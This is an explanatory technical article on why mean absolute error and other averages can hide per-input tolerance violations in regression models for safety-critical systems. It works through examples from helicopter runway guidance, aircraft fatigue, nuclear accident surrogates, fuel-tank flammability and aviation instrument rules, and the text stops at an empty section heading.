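# Per-input error tolerances and average error in regression models for safety-critical systems

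## What a per-input tolerance requires of a regression model

A regression model is a function, learned from data, that outputs a number or a vector of numbers, such as a distance or an angle. Engineers use these models in control systems to estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly or to predict future ones. The system then acts on the output or shows it to a person who does. The tolerance for an input is the largest error that the application permits on that input. A per-input tolerance specification requires the error to stay within the tolerance for every input under the model's intended operating conditions. A model can have a small average error and still violate this specification.

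Much of the explicit work on such specifications comes from aviation, and most of it is recent. European rules for learned models in aircraft are still in preparation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in March 2024 that gives a first set of objectives but, according to its foreword, no definitive guidance. EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue for comment until 12 August 2026. EASA (2026) still listed that issue as proposed in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, and also listed draft specifications on AI trustworthiness from November 2025.

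### A network that predicts where a helicopter will be

The running example comes from *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with the helicopter division of the manufacturer Leonardo. The thesis describes a hypothetical system that helps the pilot of a large helicopter line up with a runway in daylight and good visibility. A separate vision system first detects the runway. From then until the helicopter is 50 feet above the ground, a neural network predicts how far it will move in the next ten seconds.

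The network's input is the last twelve seconds of flight data, sampled five times a second. Each of the sixty samples has ten numbers: latitude and longitude, ground speed, vertical speed, height, distance to the start of the runway (the threshold), and the sine and cosine of the track and of the heading. The network outputs two numbers, the changes in latitude and longitude. Conventional software adds them to the present position, compares the predicted point with the runway centreline and draws a correction vector towards the centreline on the cockpit display. The network cannot move the controls. The pilot checks the guidance against the flight management system and makes small corrections.

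Suppose the helicopter is on course to stay on the centreline, but the network predicts a drift to the left, so the display shows a correction to the right. A pilot who follows it leaves the centreline during the descent while believing the approach is improving, unless the cross-check reveals the error.

In aviation, a failure's severity is a ranking of its effect on the aircraft, the crew and the other occupants, usually assuming it happens in the worst phase of flight. Dalla Corte rates a complete loss of runway guidance as Minor, even if the crew gets no indication of it, and misleading guidance as Major, which is more severe. Each severity has a quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable probability of the failure. The values below are for large helicopters.

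| Failure severity | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, possible non-fatal injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a small number of severe injuries or deaths | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ |

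In conventional aircraft, these objectives apply only to hardware, because software does not wear out at random. For software, regulators ask for a development process whose rigour matches the severity of a failure. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require learned components to have both a rigorous development process and measured performance that supports a numerical objective.

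### Error, averages and the test set

Write x for one input, here one twelve-second window, f(x) for the true value and f̂(x) for the model's output. The error is the difference

e(x) = f̂(x) − f(x),

and its size |e(x)| is the absolute error. If the network predicts a latitude change of 0.0050 degrees and the helicopter in fact moves 0.0062 degrees, the error is −0.0012 degrees, or about 130 metres on the ground. The minus sign means that the network predicted too little movement.

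Developers usually summarise the errors over a dataset of n inputs in a single figure. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the absolute errors:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |eᵢ|.

The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors before averaging and takes the root at the end:

RMSE = √((1/n) Σ eᵢ²).

RMSE squares the errors before averaging them, so it gives large errors more weight than MAE does. Absolute errors of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.003 degrees give an MAE of 0.0015 degrees and an RMSE of about 0.0017 degrees. Both metrics use the same unit as the output, so readers can easily compare them with a tolerance, but can also easily mistake them for a measure of whether the model meets it.

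A model's measured error depends on the dataset as well as the formula. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers use data in supervised learning. They fit f̂ to pairs of inputs and recorded values in a training set, use a validation set to choose between candidates, and evaluate the chosen model on a test set that played no part in either step. Cima and colleagues warn that testing several models on the same test set needs careful control, since it can invalidate the guarantees that the test was supposed to give.

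The recorded values are themselves noisy. For example, a satellite position fix is slightly off, and so is any displacement computed from two fixes. A developer therefore measures the gap between the model's prediction and the record, which may be a little larger or smaller than the gap between the prediction and the true value. If the record can be wrong by at most δ, a measured absolute error of no more than τ − δ is enough to show that the true absolute error is within τ. The noise hardly matters when the tolerance is much larger, but when the two are close, a test cannot determine whether borderline predictions are within tolerance.

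### The conditions in which the requirement holds

No model works everywhere, so the requirement needs a boundary. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions in which the model is meant to work. For the runway network, Dalla Corte sets it out mostly as ranges of the input variables:

- height between 50 and 3,000 feet, and no more than 10 kilometres to the runway threshold;
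- ground speed between 120 and 160 knots, with a descent of 200 to 2,000 feet per minute;
- a position within 0.05 degrees of the runway in latitude and in longitude;
- a track within 15 degrees of the runway's direction, and a heading within 20 degrees of it.

Conventional software checks these ranges in flight and switches the guidance off when the data fall outside them.

EASA's definition of the ODD covers the ranges of the operating conditions, how often each condition occurs, and how the conditions depend on one another, since the sensible range of one variable may change with the value of another. A fast, steep approach from the edge of the permitted area may lie inside every range and yet hardly ever happen. A requirement on every input applies to that approach as fully as to routine ones, but the approach has little effect on an average over recorded flights. To avoid overlooking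 such cases, engineers can divide the ODD into operating regions and examine each one separately. For a system that also flies after dark, one region could be night with low visibility.

### The specification and its four forms

With these terms the per-input tolerance specification is one line:

|f̂(x) − f(x)| ≤ τ(x) for every x in the ODD.

An input that breaks the inequality is a violation, and the violation rate is the share of inputs that are violations. Dalla Corte calls this the exceedance rate. If the output has two components, as the runway network's does, the inequality can apply to each component separately.

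A violation concerns only the model's output, whereas EASA defines a failure as an occurrence after which a component can no longer function as intended. Dalla Corte assumes that the tolerance is well calibrated, so that exceeding it results in a failure. If the tolerance is too wide, dangerous outputs are accepted, and if it is too narrow, the violation count includes errors that would not matter to a pilot.

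The formula also assumes that the input determines the true value, which is only approximately true for a prediction. Two helicopters can have the same twelve-second history and then follow different paths because one meets a gust. Dalla Corte lists wind among the sources of uncertainty because the network has no explicit wind data. If the same input can lead to two outcomes more than 2τ apart, no single prediction lies within τ of both. More training cannot remove this limit, so the engineers would have to add an input, predict less far ahead or accept a wider tolerance.

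The tolerance τ(x) can take several forms.

A constant tolerance is the same number for every input, τ(x) = c. The runway network has a constant tolerance of 0.0033 degrees for each of its two outputs. A constant tolerance is the easiest kind to state and test, and it suits cases where an error of a given size does the same harm whatever the input.

A relative tolerance is a fixed share of the true value, τ(x) = r·|f(x)|. A sensor that measures the distance to an obstacle might have to be accurate to within 10 per cent, which permits an error of 100 metres at one kilometre and one metre at ten metres. A relative tolerance becomes too strict when the true value is near zero. A helicopter approaching a runway that points due east hardly changes its latitude, so a relative tolerance on the latitude change would require near-perfect predictions for no safety benefit. A common remedy is to set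 the tolerance to the relative value or a fixed minimum, whichever is larger.

A tolerance may also vary with the input. Position errors matter more close to the runway than ten kilometres out, so a designer could permit an error of 300 metres at that distance and let the limit decrease linearly to 30 metres at the threshold. The tolerance is then τ(x) = 30 + 0.027·d(x), where d(x) is the distance in metres and the numbers are only illustrative. The distance is one of the network's inputs, so software on board can calculate the current limit at any moment. It cannot do that with a relative tolerance, which is calculated from the true value, because the true value is not available on board.

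A one-sided tolerance treats errors in one direction differently from errors in the other. Braking distance is the standard case. With figures that Pai uses for a taxiing aircraft, a speed of 30 knots and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the aircraft needs about 20 metres to stop once the brakes are on. If a model estimates 15 metres, the aircraft brakes too late and stops 5 metres past the line. If the model estimates 25 metres, the aircraft stops 5 metres short of it. The absolute value in the basic formula hides this difference, so the specification has to keep the sign of the error and use two limits:

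−τ₋(x) ≤ f̂(x) − f(x) ≤ τ₊(x).

For the braking distance, τ₋ is zero because the model must never underestimate. The upper limit τ₊ can be large, but it must be finite. Otherwise a useless model that always predicts one kilometre would meet the specification.

### Three claims that sound alike

Developers who call a regression model accurate may mean that its average error is small, that its error exceeds the tolerance on few of the tested inputs, or that its error stays within the tolerance on every input in the ODD.

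To claim that a model's average error on a test set is small, a developer needs only reliable recorded values for that set and does not need a per-input tolerance. To extend the claim to future flights, the developer also needs the test set to be representative, which in EASA's glossary means that its key characteristics are distributed much as they are in actual use. The developer must then allow for the chance that the average error on the test set was low by luck.

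To claim that few tested inputs violate the tolerance, a developer needs the same data and a value of τ(x) for each input. These values should be set on safety grounds before the violations are counted. Otherwise the developer can pick limits that the model already meets. The count covers only the tested inputs. Operators want to know how often violations will occur in service, and estimating that again requires a representative sample and a statistical margin.

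As Pai points out, a trained network that no longer learns gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so an input that produces a violation today will produce it on every later flight. Chance enters through which inputs the network receives, so Pai defines a model's failure probability as the long-run share of incorrect responses when inputs arrive with the frequencies of real operation. The same network could therefore have different violation rates at two airports with different winds and approach paths.

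The claim that no input in the ODD violates the tolerance is false if even one input does, however rarely that input occurs. The claim is close to what Pai calls correctness, where the model's response equals the required one for every possible input. A regression model will practically never match a continuous quantity exactly, so the tolerance only requires the response to be close enough, but still for every input.

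Testing can find such a violation but cannot show that none exists. One input to the runway network holds 600 numbers. Even if each could take only two values, there would be about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ inputs. The physics of flight rules out nearly all of those combinations, but far more remain than anyone can fly or simulate. Ruling out violations therefore requires a mathematical proof that covers whole ranges of inputs at once.

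Such a proof needs a limit on what the network can output over a range of inputs and a description of the true value over the same range. Engineers can in principle derive the output limit from the network's weights. The true value is often harder to describe. For the helicopter, there is no exact formula for where it will be in ten seconds, only recordings of where helicopters went. The true value is easier to get for what EASA calls a surrogate model, a mathematical model that stands in for a complex system such as an engine. If the surrogate is a network that replaces an existing calculation, engineers can run the original calculation at any input and compare the result with the network's output.

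## Why mean absolute error can hide violations

Many small errors can offset a few very large ones in a mean absolute error (MAE), but a tolerance applies to each input separately. Dalla Corte objects to every aggregated metric because a model can have a very good MAE and still be critically wrong in places, and proposes counting violations directly with the exceedance rate.

### Two models and one tolerance

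Suppose that two models estimate the distance to an obstacle, and that the application permits an error of up to 2 metres on every input. Model A is wrong by 1.9 metres every time. Model B is wrong by 0.1 metres on 98 per cent of inputs and by 10 metres on the other 2 per cent. Model B's averages are

MAE = 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 10 ≈ 0.30 metres

RMSE = √(0.98 × 0.1² + 0.02 × 10²) ≈ 1.42 metres.

| | Model A | Model B |
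|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.9 m | 0.30 m |
| RMSE | 1.9 m | 1.42 m |
| Largest error | 1.9 m | 10 m |
| Violation rate | 0% | 2% |

Both MAE and RMSE rank model B first, although only model B violates the tolerance. A developer who chose by MAE would pick the model that is 10 metres wrong on one input in fifty. RMSE comes closer to the right ranking because it gives large errors more weight. Model B's RMSE would exceed model A's if the 10-metre errors made up more than 3.6 per cent of inputs, but its MAE would exceed model A's only above about 18 per cent.

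Model A is not a very good model. Its errors are only 0.1 metres within the tolerance, so a test cannot confirm that it meets the tolerance if the recorded distances can be wrong by 0.2 metres. But if its errors always have the same sign, the developer can remove them by correcting every output by 1.9 metres. The developer cannot correct Model B in a similar way until somebody finds out which inputs cause the 10-metre errors, and neither average helps identify them.

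### What an average does guarantee

An average error still limits how common violations can be. Suppose that k of n inputs are violations of a constant tolerance τ. Each of them adds more than τ to the sum of the absolute errors, and the other inputs add at least zero, so the sum is at least kτ. Dividing by nτ gives

violation rate = k/n ≤ MAE/τ.

This is Markov's inequality, a general result about averages of quantities that cannot be negative. The same argument works for squared errors, because each violation adds more than τ² to their sum:

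violation rate ≤ (RMSE/τ)².

For model B the two bounds are 15 per cent and 50 per cent, and the true rate is 2 per cent. For model A they are 95 per cent and 90 per cent, and the true rate is zero. The bounds hold in both cases but are loose, and they also rank model B, which violates the tolerance, ahead of model A, which does not. Since both bounds are valid, an engineer who knows both averages can use the smaller one, which is the squared bound whenever RMSE² is less than τ times MAE.

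Tightening either bound requires more information about the errors. Suppose a model is exactly right on 75 per cent of inputs and wrong by 2.001 metres on the other 25 per cent. Its MAE is 0.50025 metres, so Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 25.01 per cent on the violation rate, which is actually 25 per cent. The squared bound is 25.03 per cent. As the large errors shrink towards 2 metres, both bounds converge to the true rate. They would equal it at exactly 2 metres if an error of that size counted as a violation, but the definition used here counts only larger errors.

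It is very hard to guarantee a low violation rate from average error alone. The runway network's tolerance of 0.0033 degrees is about 370 metres in the north–south direction. The MAE would have to be 100,000 times smaller than this, or less than 4 millimetres, to guarantee that at most one input in 100,000 violates the tolerance. With RMSE, the factor is the square root of 100,000, about 316, and the limit is roughly 1.2 metres. Predictions of a helicopter's position ten seconds ahead will not be accurate enough to meet either limit.

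### The shape of the tail

Engineers can get much tighter bounds than these if they know how the errors are distributed. If the tolerance is four times the MAE, Markov's inequality guarantees only that the violation rate is at most 25 per cent.

Suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. The share of errors larger than τ is then e^(−τ/MAE), which here is e⁻⁴, or about 1.8 per cent. If the errors instead follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the MAE is σ√(2/π), or about 0.80σ. In that case τ, at four times the MAE, is 3.19σ, and only about 0.14 per cent of errors are larger.

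| What is known about the errors | Violation rate when τ = 4 × MAE | MAE needed for at most 1 violation in 100,000, with τ = 370 m |
|---|---|---|
| Only the MAE | up to 25% | 4 mm |
| Laplace distribution | 1.8% | 32 m |
| Gaussian distribution | 0.14% | 66 m |

All three rows of the middle column have the same MAE and tolerance, yet the highest rate is more than 170 times the lowest. The difference comes entirely from the tail, the share of errors much larger than the average.

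The overall error distribution can have a heavy tail even if the errors are Gaussian in every operating region. If the standard deviation is 0.5 metres on 95 per cent of inputs and 3 metres on the other 5 per cent, perhaps those from nights with low visibility, the overall MAE is 0.50 metres, a quarter of the 2-metre tolerance. An engineer who assumed a single Gaussian distribution would expect 0.14 per cent of inputs to violate the tolerance. The actual rate is 2.5 per cent, and nearly all the violations are among the 5 per cent of inputs with the larger standard deviation, half of which exceed the tolerance.

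The ratio of RMSE to MAE roughly indicates how heavy the tail of the error distribution is. It is 1 when all errors have the same size, 1.25 for Gaussian errors, 1.41 for Laplace errors and 4.8 for model B. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two averages on data with rare extreme values. The study trained random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees, on four fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, five times over.

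On 20,640 records of California house prices, the MAE was 0.3308 and the RMSE 0.5085, a ratio of 1.54. On about two million measurements of household electricity consumption, they were 0.0216 and 0.0401, a ratio of 1.86. Both ratios exceed the Laplace value. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to luxury homes in the housing data and to short spikes in consumption in the electricity data.

The study recommends MAE where extreme errors are anomalies that should not dominate the evaluation, and RMSE where large errors are dangerous. This advice is reasonable when the choice is between those two metrics, but model B shows that RMSE can also rank a violating model first. The study sets no tolerance, so its averages do not show how many predictions would have been unacceptable to a user. With a tolerance of 1 on the house-price scale, for example, the two bounds would allow up to 33 per cent and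 26 per cent of predictions to exceed it.

### Tolerances that vary with the input

When the tolerance varies, even the size of an error is not enough to identify a violation. The illustrative tolerance for runway guidance shrinks from 300 metres at a distance of ten kilometres to 30 metres at the threshold. Suppose half the test inputs come from ten kilometres out and half from the threshold. One network is wrong by 200 metres at ten kilometres and by 20 metres at the threshold. Its MAE is 110 metres, but it never violates the tolerance. Another network is wrong by 50 metres on every input. Its MAE is lower, at 50 metres, but it violates the tolerance on every input at the threshold.

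The remedy is to divide each error by its own tolerance before doing anything else:

r(x) = |f̂(x) − f(x)| / τ(x).

An input is a violation exactly when r(x) is greater than 1, whatever its tolerance. For the network without violations, r is 0.67 at both distances. For the other network, it is 0.17 far out and 1.67 at the threshold. Markov's inequality also applies to r, so the violation rate is at most the average of r. But averaging can hide a few very large ratios, just as it can hide large errors in the MAE. The largest r in the test set avoids this problem, because the model meets the tolerance on all tested inputs exactly when that value is at most 1.

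With a one-sided tolerance, the developer divides positive errors by τ₊ and negative errors by τ₋. The division fails if either limit is zero, as it is for underestimates of braking distance. All underestimates are then violations, so the developer can count them directly.

### What training on absolute error aims at

Many developers also use MAE as the loss when training the model. The loss is a number that summarises the errors on the training data, and training adjusts the network's weights to reduce it. Using MAE as the loss therefore affects the tail of the error distribution.

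When the same input has different true values on different occasions, the model still has to give one output, c, for all of them. Raising c by a small step adds that step to the error when the true value lies below c and subtracts it when the true value lies above. The average error therefore falls as long as more than half of the true values lie above c, and it is lowest at their median. Training on absolute error pushes the output for each input toward this median, called the conditional median. Average squared error is lowest at the mean of the true values instead.

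Neither target depends on the tolerance. Suppose the same sensor reading corresponds to a distance of 20 metres 90 per cent of the time and 23 metres the other 10 per cent, and the tolerance is again 2 metres.

| Output | How it arises | MAE | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | median, from training on absolute error | 0.30 m | 10% |
| 20.3 m | mean, from training on squared error | 0.54 m | 10% |
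| 21.5 m | halfway between the two distances | 1.50 m | 0% |

Only the last output is within 2 metres of both distances, but its MAE is five times that of the median. Even a perfectly trained model would produce one of the other two outputs, and more data of the same kind would make this more certain.

Rare conditions also carry little weight in the loss. If fog makes up 0.5 per cent of the training data and the model is wrong by 10 metres in fog, removing those errors would lower the MAE by 0.05 metres. An improvement of 5 centimetres on all the other inputs would lower it by about as much. Real networks have limited size and few examples of fog, so an adjustment that helps in fog can make the common inputs slightly worse and increase the loss overall. A sufficiently flexible network with unlimited data would not face this trade-off, because it could reach the best output for every input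 separately.

Training on absolute error can add to the problem. Training usually changes the weights according to the slope of the loss, and absolute error has the same slope at an error of 10 metres as at 10 centimetres. The slope of squared error is a hundred times steeper at the larger error. Developers can instead choose a loss designed around the tolerance.

### Fatigue damage in aircraft wings

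*A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures* (Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez et al., 2025) reports in detail the errors of networks trained on absolute error. Fatigue is the gradual damage that repeated loads do to metal, and the study defines fatigue life as the number of flights until a detectable crack forms. The true values came from conventional engineering calculations for 38 places on the wing of a tactical aircraft, seven mission types and four levels of local stress concentration. For each place, the study used five mission types for training, one for validation and one for testing.

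The pipeline first predicts the stresses at each place from flight data such as altitude, airspeed and mass. One neural network then predicts the damage from the large load swing that occurs once per flight, as the aircraft takes off and lands. Another predicts the damage from gusts and manoeuvres. Conventional software adds the two and divides the number of flights by the total damage to get the fatigue life.

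The table reports relative error, which is the absolute error as a percentage of the true value. The test sets for the two kinds of damage had 123 and 107 points.

| Predicted quantity | Mean | Median | Third quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from the ground–air–ground swing | 8.12% | 3.67% | 9.40% | 80.95% |
| Damage from gusts and manoeuvres | 9.49% | 4.94% | 8.40% | 202.29% |
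| Fatigue life, all test points | 11.37% | 3.60% | 9.02% | 424.89% |
| Fatigue life between 10³ and 10⁶ flights | 3.99% | 2.88% | 5.34% | 17.65% |

For gusts, manoeuvres and fatigue life as a whole, the mean error is higher than the third quartile, so at least three quarters of the test points have errors below the mean. A small group of large errors has raised the average. The maximum error is about 21 times the mean for gust damage and 37 times the mean for fatigue life.

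Whether these errors are dangerous depends on where they occur. Ladrón and colleagues plotted each error against the true damage and found the outliers mainly at low damage, where the part lasts a very long time. This tendency was weak but statistically significant for the ground–air–ground swing, and not significant for gusts and manoeuvres. The last row of the table excludes lives above a million flights, which they regard as uncritical, and its largest error is below 18 per cent.

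Ladrón and colleagues attribute the pattern to the loss, which they expect to penalise errors more at high damage. But they took the logarithm of the damage before training, so the loss depends only on the ratio of predicted to true damage, and predicting twice the true damage is penalised equally at high and low damage. Dividing by the true value is a more likely cause, since the same absolute error becomes a larger percentage as the true value shrinks. Liu and colleagues measured this effect on bicycle rentals in Seoul, where the average error was about 15 bicycles and hours of low demand inflated the average percentage error to 16.6 per cent.

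The percentages also don't show whether a prediction was too high or too low, although for fatigue life an overestimate is the dangerous error. A predicted life cannot be negative, so an underestimate can never be wrong by more than 100 per cent. The largest error, 424.89 per cent, must therefore be an overestimate, with a predicted life more than five times the true one. It happened to affect a part that lasts over a million flights, which the mean error of 11.37 per cent does not show. The study suggests future work on losses that penalise such unsafe overestimates more heavily.

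Even within the restricted range, the errors have a fairly heavy tail. Ladrón and colleagues used the validation data to derive a limit of 13.5 per cent that should cover about 95 per cent of predictions with lives between 10³ and 10⁶ flights, and 95.24 per cent of the test predictions stayed within it. That limit is 3.4 times the mean error, whereas the multiple would be about 2.5 for Gaussian errors and 3.0 for Laplace errors. The test set is too small to distinguish 3.4 from 3.0 confidently, but an engineer who assumed Gaussian errors would have set the limit too low.

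### A simulated nuclear accident

In *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (2026), Jeong, Khanal and colleagues trained a surrogate for the computer code engineers use to simulate severe reactor accidents. Each of the 11,000 simulations in their data covers 72 hours of the same accident, in which a Korean reactor type loses all cooling water for its components. The model is a Transformer, a type of neural network that weighs the different moments in a sequence against one another. It predicts ten pressures, temperatures and water levels one step ahead, then uses its predictions as input for the next step. It was trained with squared error, so this case also shows that switching from absolute to squared error does not remove the tail of large errors.

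When the model received true values at every step, its MAE was 0.0030 on a scale where 1 is a variable's full range. When it ran on its own predictions in 15-minute steps, the MAE over 1,100 unseen scenarios rose to 0.0257, or 2.6 per cent of the range, and the RMSE rose to 0.0468. Such a small average could hide poor predictions in individual scenarios, so Jeong and colleagues also calculated the coefficient of determination, R², for each scenario. R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and below zero when the model does worse than a constant prediction at each variable's average. The median R² was 0.938, but R² was below zero in 35 scenarios, or 3.2 per cent.

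Jeong and colleagues also set tolerances for the temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor core. A scenario failed if the predicted peak was wrong by more than 100 kelvins, if the predicted and true temperatures crossed 1,477 kelvins more than an hour apart, or if only one of them crossed it. Of the 550 scenarios in this check, 21.3 per cent failed. They chose these tolerances for the study and do not present them as validated operating limits. The percentage is also a share of whole 72-hour scenarios, each with hundreds of predictions, so it is not a violation rate per input.

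The way the MAE averages errors helps explain the gap between 2.6 per cent and 21.3 per cent. Each scenario's MAE averages 2,790 errors, from 279 predicted steps and ten variables. If the core temperature were wrong by its entire range for a whole hour, that would affect four of these errors and add only 0.0014 to the MAE. Conversely, the scenario with the lowest R², −1.795, had a predicted peak temperature only 39.4 kelvins off, which was within the tolerance.

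Jeong and colleagues also varied the time step and the number of past steps that the model receives. Two of these comparisons show the same conflict as models A and B.

| Time step | Past steps | MAE | RMSE | Scenarios with R² below zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3 | 0.0723 | 0.1163 | 10.1% |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 0.0544 | 0.0852 | 16.2% |
| 60 minutes | 10 | 0.0170 | 0.0295 | 1.4% |
| 60 minutes | 30 | 0.0129 | 0.0225 | 4.1% |

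In both pairs, the model with the lower MAE and RMSE fails on more scenarios. The 60-minute comparison is harder to interpret because a model that needs 30 past steps starts from 30 hours of true data and predicts only the later, usually quieter part of the accident. With 5-minute steps, the two forecasts begin little more than two hours apart, so the later start is a less likely explanation. Each row comes from a single training run. For their main model, Jeong and colleagues minimised the share of failed scenarios first and considered typical accuracy only afterwards, because they judged that rare catastrophic errors matter more in a safety-relevant application.

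Better overall accuracy did not guarantee that the temperature tolerances held. One filter accepts only predictions that stay close to the training data on average. In four training runs, it accepted about 37 per cent of scenarios, none with an R² below zero. Averaged over the four runs, 8.8 per cent of the accepted scenarios still violated the temperature tolerances.

### Flammable minutes in a fuel tank

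*Towards Trustworthy Surrogate Models for Augmenting Certification*, by Heidari, Werthen-Brabants and colleagues, is a collaboration between Ghent University and Boeing on a safety question that depends mostly on rare conditions. Some aircraft feed nitrogen-enriched air into their fuel tanks to reduce the risk of explosion. Certifying this system involves simulating more than 10,000 flights to find out how often the contents of a tank could ignite. The simulations are slow, so the researchers trained neural networks on 12,000 of them and held back a quarter of the data for testing.

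The networks predict ten temperatures and nine oxygen percentages for every minute of a flight. Conventional software then classes a minute as flammable if at least one temperature is in the dangerous range and at least one oxygen value exceeds its limit. An earlier network, which predicted 109 outputs at once, classed 99.918 per cent of minutes correctly but recognised only 93.70 per cent of the flammable ones, missing about one in sixteen.

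The two figures are compatible because flammable minutes are rare. The reported error rates imply that flammable minutes made up about 0.7 per cent of the test data. Software that labelled every minute safe would be right more than 99 per cent of the time and would miss every dangerous one. Accuracy measures the share of correct decisions, not average error, but it hides rare failures for the same reason the MAE does.

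Heidari and colleagues then trained several networks on only the 19 outputs that matter for flammability and averaged their predictions. Accuracy rose by 0.055 percentage points, to 99.973 per cent. This small rise barely reflects a much more important change, a fall in the share of flammable minutes that the system missed from 6.3 to 1.4 per cent.

The case also shows how to derive a tolerance from a decision limit. If the true oxygen level is far below its limit, a sizeable error does not change the classification. If it is just above the limit, a tiny underestimate can make a flammable minute look safe. The permitted error is roughly the distance to the limit, so it is smallest in the minutes that are hardest to classify. The study gives RMSE only on scaled charts and does not report the largest error, so readers cannot check the predicted temperatures and oxygen levels against such a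 tolerance.

### What mean absolute error is good for

MAE is still a reasonable measure of average error. It has the same units as the output, and a single faulty record affects it less than it affects RMSE. If a model is wrong by 1 metre on each of 1,000 inputs and a recording fault turns one of those errors into 100 metres, the MAE rises from 1 to 1.1 metres and the RMSE from 1 to 3.3 metres. Dalla Corte notes that some statisticians have advised using MAE instead of squared-error measures altogether.

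MAE is also stable from one training run to the next. Jeong and colleagues trained the same model four times with different random starting points. The MAE ranged only from 0.0247 to 0.0270, while the number of scenarios with an R² below zero ranged from 30 to 53. Because chance affects it less, MAE is a good choice for checking whether a change to the model has improved typical accuracy. But two runs with almost the same MAE can differ greatly in how many scenarios they predict badly. One run had an MAE of 0.0257 and 35 scenarios with an R² below zero, while another had an MAE of 0.0262 and 51 such scenarios.

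Average error and large errors often fall together. When Jeong and colleagues changed their training procedure to include some of the model's own predictions as inputs, the MAE fell by 38 per cent and the share of failed scenarios fell from 9.7 to 3.2 per cent. The networks that Heidari and colleagues trained on fewer outputs had a lower RMSE on every output and missed fewer flammable minutes. Average error is therefore useful during development for discarding clearly inferior models. Makers of glucose sensors also compare devices by average relative error.

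A violation count also loses information, because it ignores the size of each error. Errors of 2.01 metres and 200 metres each count once, and an error of 1.9 metres does not count. Model A has no violations, so its small margin is visible only in the size of its errors. With few test inputs, every candidate may have zero violations, but the MAE can still distinguish between them.

MAE is most informative when engineers know the distribution of the errors. If they have good evidence that the errors follow a Laplace distribution, they can calculate the violation rate for any constant tolerance τ from the MAE alone, as e^(−τ/MAE). The evidence has to cover the far tail, where test data are scarcest, and hold separately in each operating region.

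## Tolerances that existing rules set in aviation and glucose sensing

Regulators set limits on the errors of individual outputs long before aircraft used neural networks. Some rules vary the limit with the input, others allow a stated share of outputs to exceed it, and a few do both. The rules apply to a complete instrument or system, however it produces its output.

### Altimeters

An altimeter measures air pressure and displays the altitude at which a standard atmosphere would have that pressure. *Appendix E to Part 43* of the US Code of Federal Regulations describes how to test one. A repair shop exposes the altimeter to a series of known pressures, holds each for one to ten minutes, and compares the reading with the corresponding altitude. The tests go up to the highest altitude at which the aircraft normally flies, and the error must be within the tolerance at every test point.

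| Altitude | Tolerance | Tolerance as a share of altitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet | ±20 feet | 2.0% |
| 10,000 feet | ±80 feet | 0.80% |
| 20,000 feet | ±130 feet | 0.65% |
| 30,000 feet | ±180 feet | 0.60% |
| 40,000 feet | ±230 feet | 0.58% |
| 50,000 feet | ±280 feet | 0.56% |

The full table gives tolerances for 23 altitudes. From 10,000 feet upwards, the tolerance is exactly 30 feet plus 5 feet for every 1,000 feet of altitude. These figures come from a copy of the regulations checked in January 2026 and match the official print of *Pt. 43, App. E* (2012).

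The appendix gives no reason for the growth, but much of it occurs because air thins with height, so the same pressure error corresponds to more feet. By the table's pressures, a climb of 1,000 feet lowers the pressure by 1.07 inches of mercury at sea level and by about 0.19 inches near 50,000 feet. From the bottom of the table to the top, the tolerance therefore grows fourteenfold in feet but only from about 0.02 to 0.05 inches in pressure.

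An altimeter must be within tolerance at every test point, but the rule does not check other altitudes. Under the operating rule in the eCFR, the official online edition of the regulations, an aircraft may fly on instruments in controlled airspace only if its altimeters have passed this test within the past 24 months. A few readings every two years are good evidence that a mechanical altimeter is accurate, because its error changes gradually with altitude. They would be much weaker evidence for a neural network, which can be accurate at two neighbouring inputs and wrong between them. The table does not automatically apply to altimeters that calculate altitude in a computer. Their manufacturers may develop their own tests and limits with the regulator's approval.

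Aircraft also report their altitude to air traffic control automatically. When a repair shop tests the installed equipment, the reported altitude must be within 125 feet of the one on the altimeter. *Data Correspondence Between Automatically Reported Pressure Altitude Data and the Pilot's Altitude*, from the flight-training company Angle of Attack, reproduces the operating rule for the same equipment, which applies the same limit "on a 95 percent probability basis". The operating rule therefore allows 5 per cent of reports to exceed the limit, while the repair-shop test allows none, so equipment that exceeded it in 4 per cent of its reports could comply with the operating rule and still fail the test.

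### Required Navigation Performance

Required Navigation Performance (RNP) limits an aircraft's position error for a specified share of flight time. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, assigns a distance in nautical miles to each type of RNP route or approach. On a final approach with RNP 0.3, the aircraft must be within 0.3 nautical miles (556 metres) of its intended path for at least 95 per cent of the flight time.

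Under RNP 0.3, the error is the distance between the aircraft's actual position and the path it should be following. It includes errors in the estimated position, in the stored path, and in how the pilot or autopilot follows that path, so a model that only estimates position cannot be allowed the full 556 metres. Engineers can derive a tolerance for a neural network from RNP 0.3, but the rule does not set one.

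The 95 per cent requirement alone would let an aircraft stray any distance from its path for three minutes in every hour. RNP therefore also requires the navigation system, alone or together with the pilot, to raise an alert if the aircraft no longer meets the 95 per cent requirement, or if the probability of a sideways error of more than twice the RNP distance exceeds 10⁻⁵. Both requirements help keep aircraft apart and away from terrain, because planners use the RNP distance to space routes and to keep approach paths clear of obstacles.

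### Automatic landing

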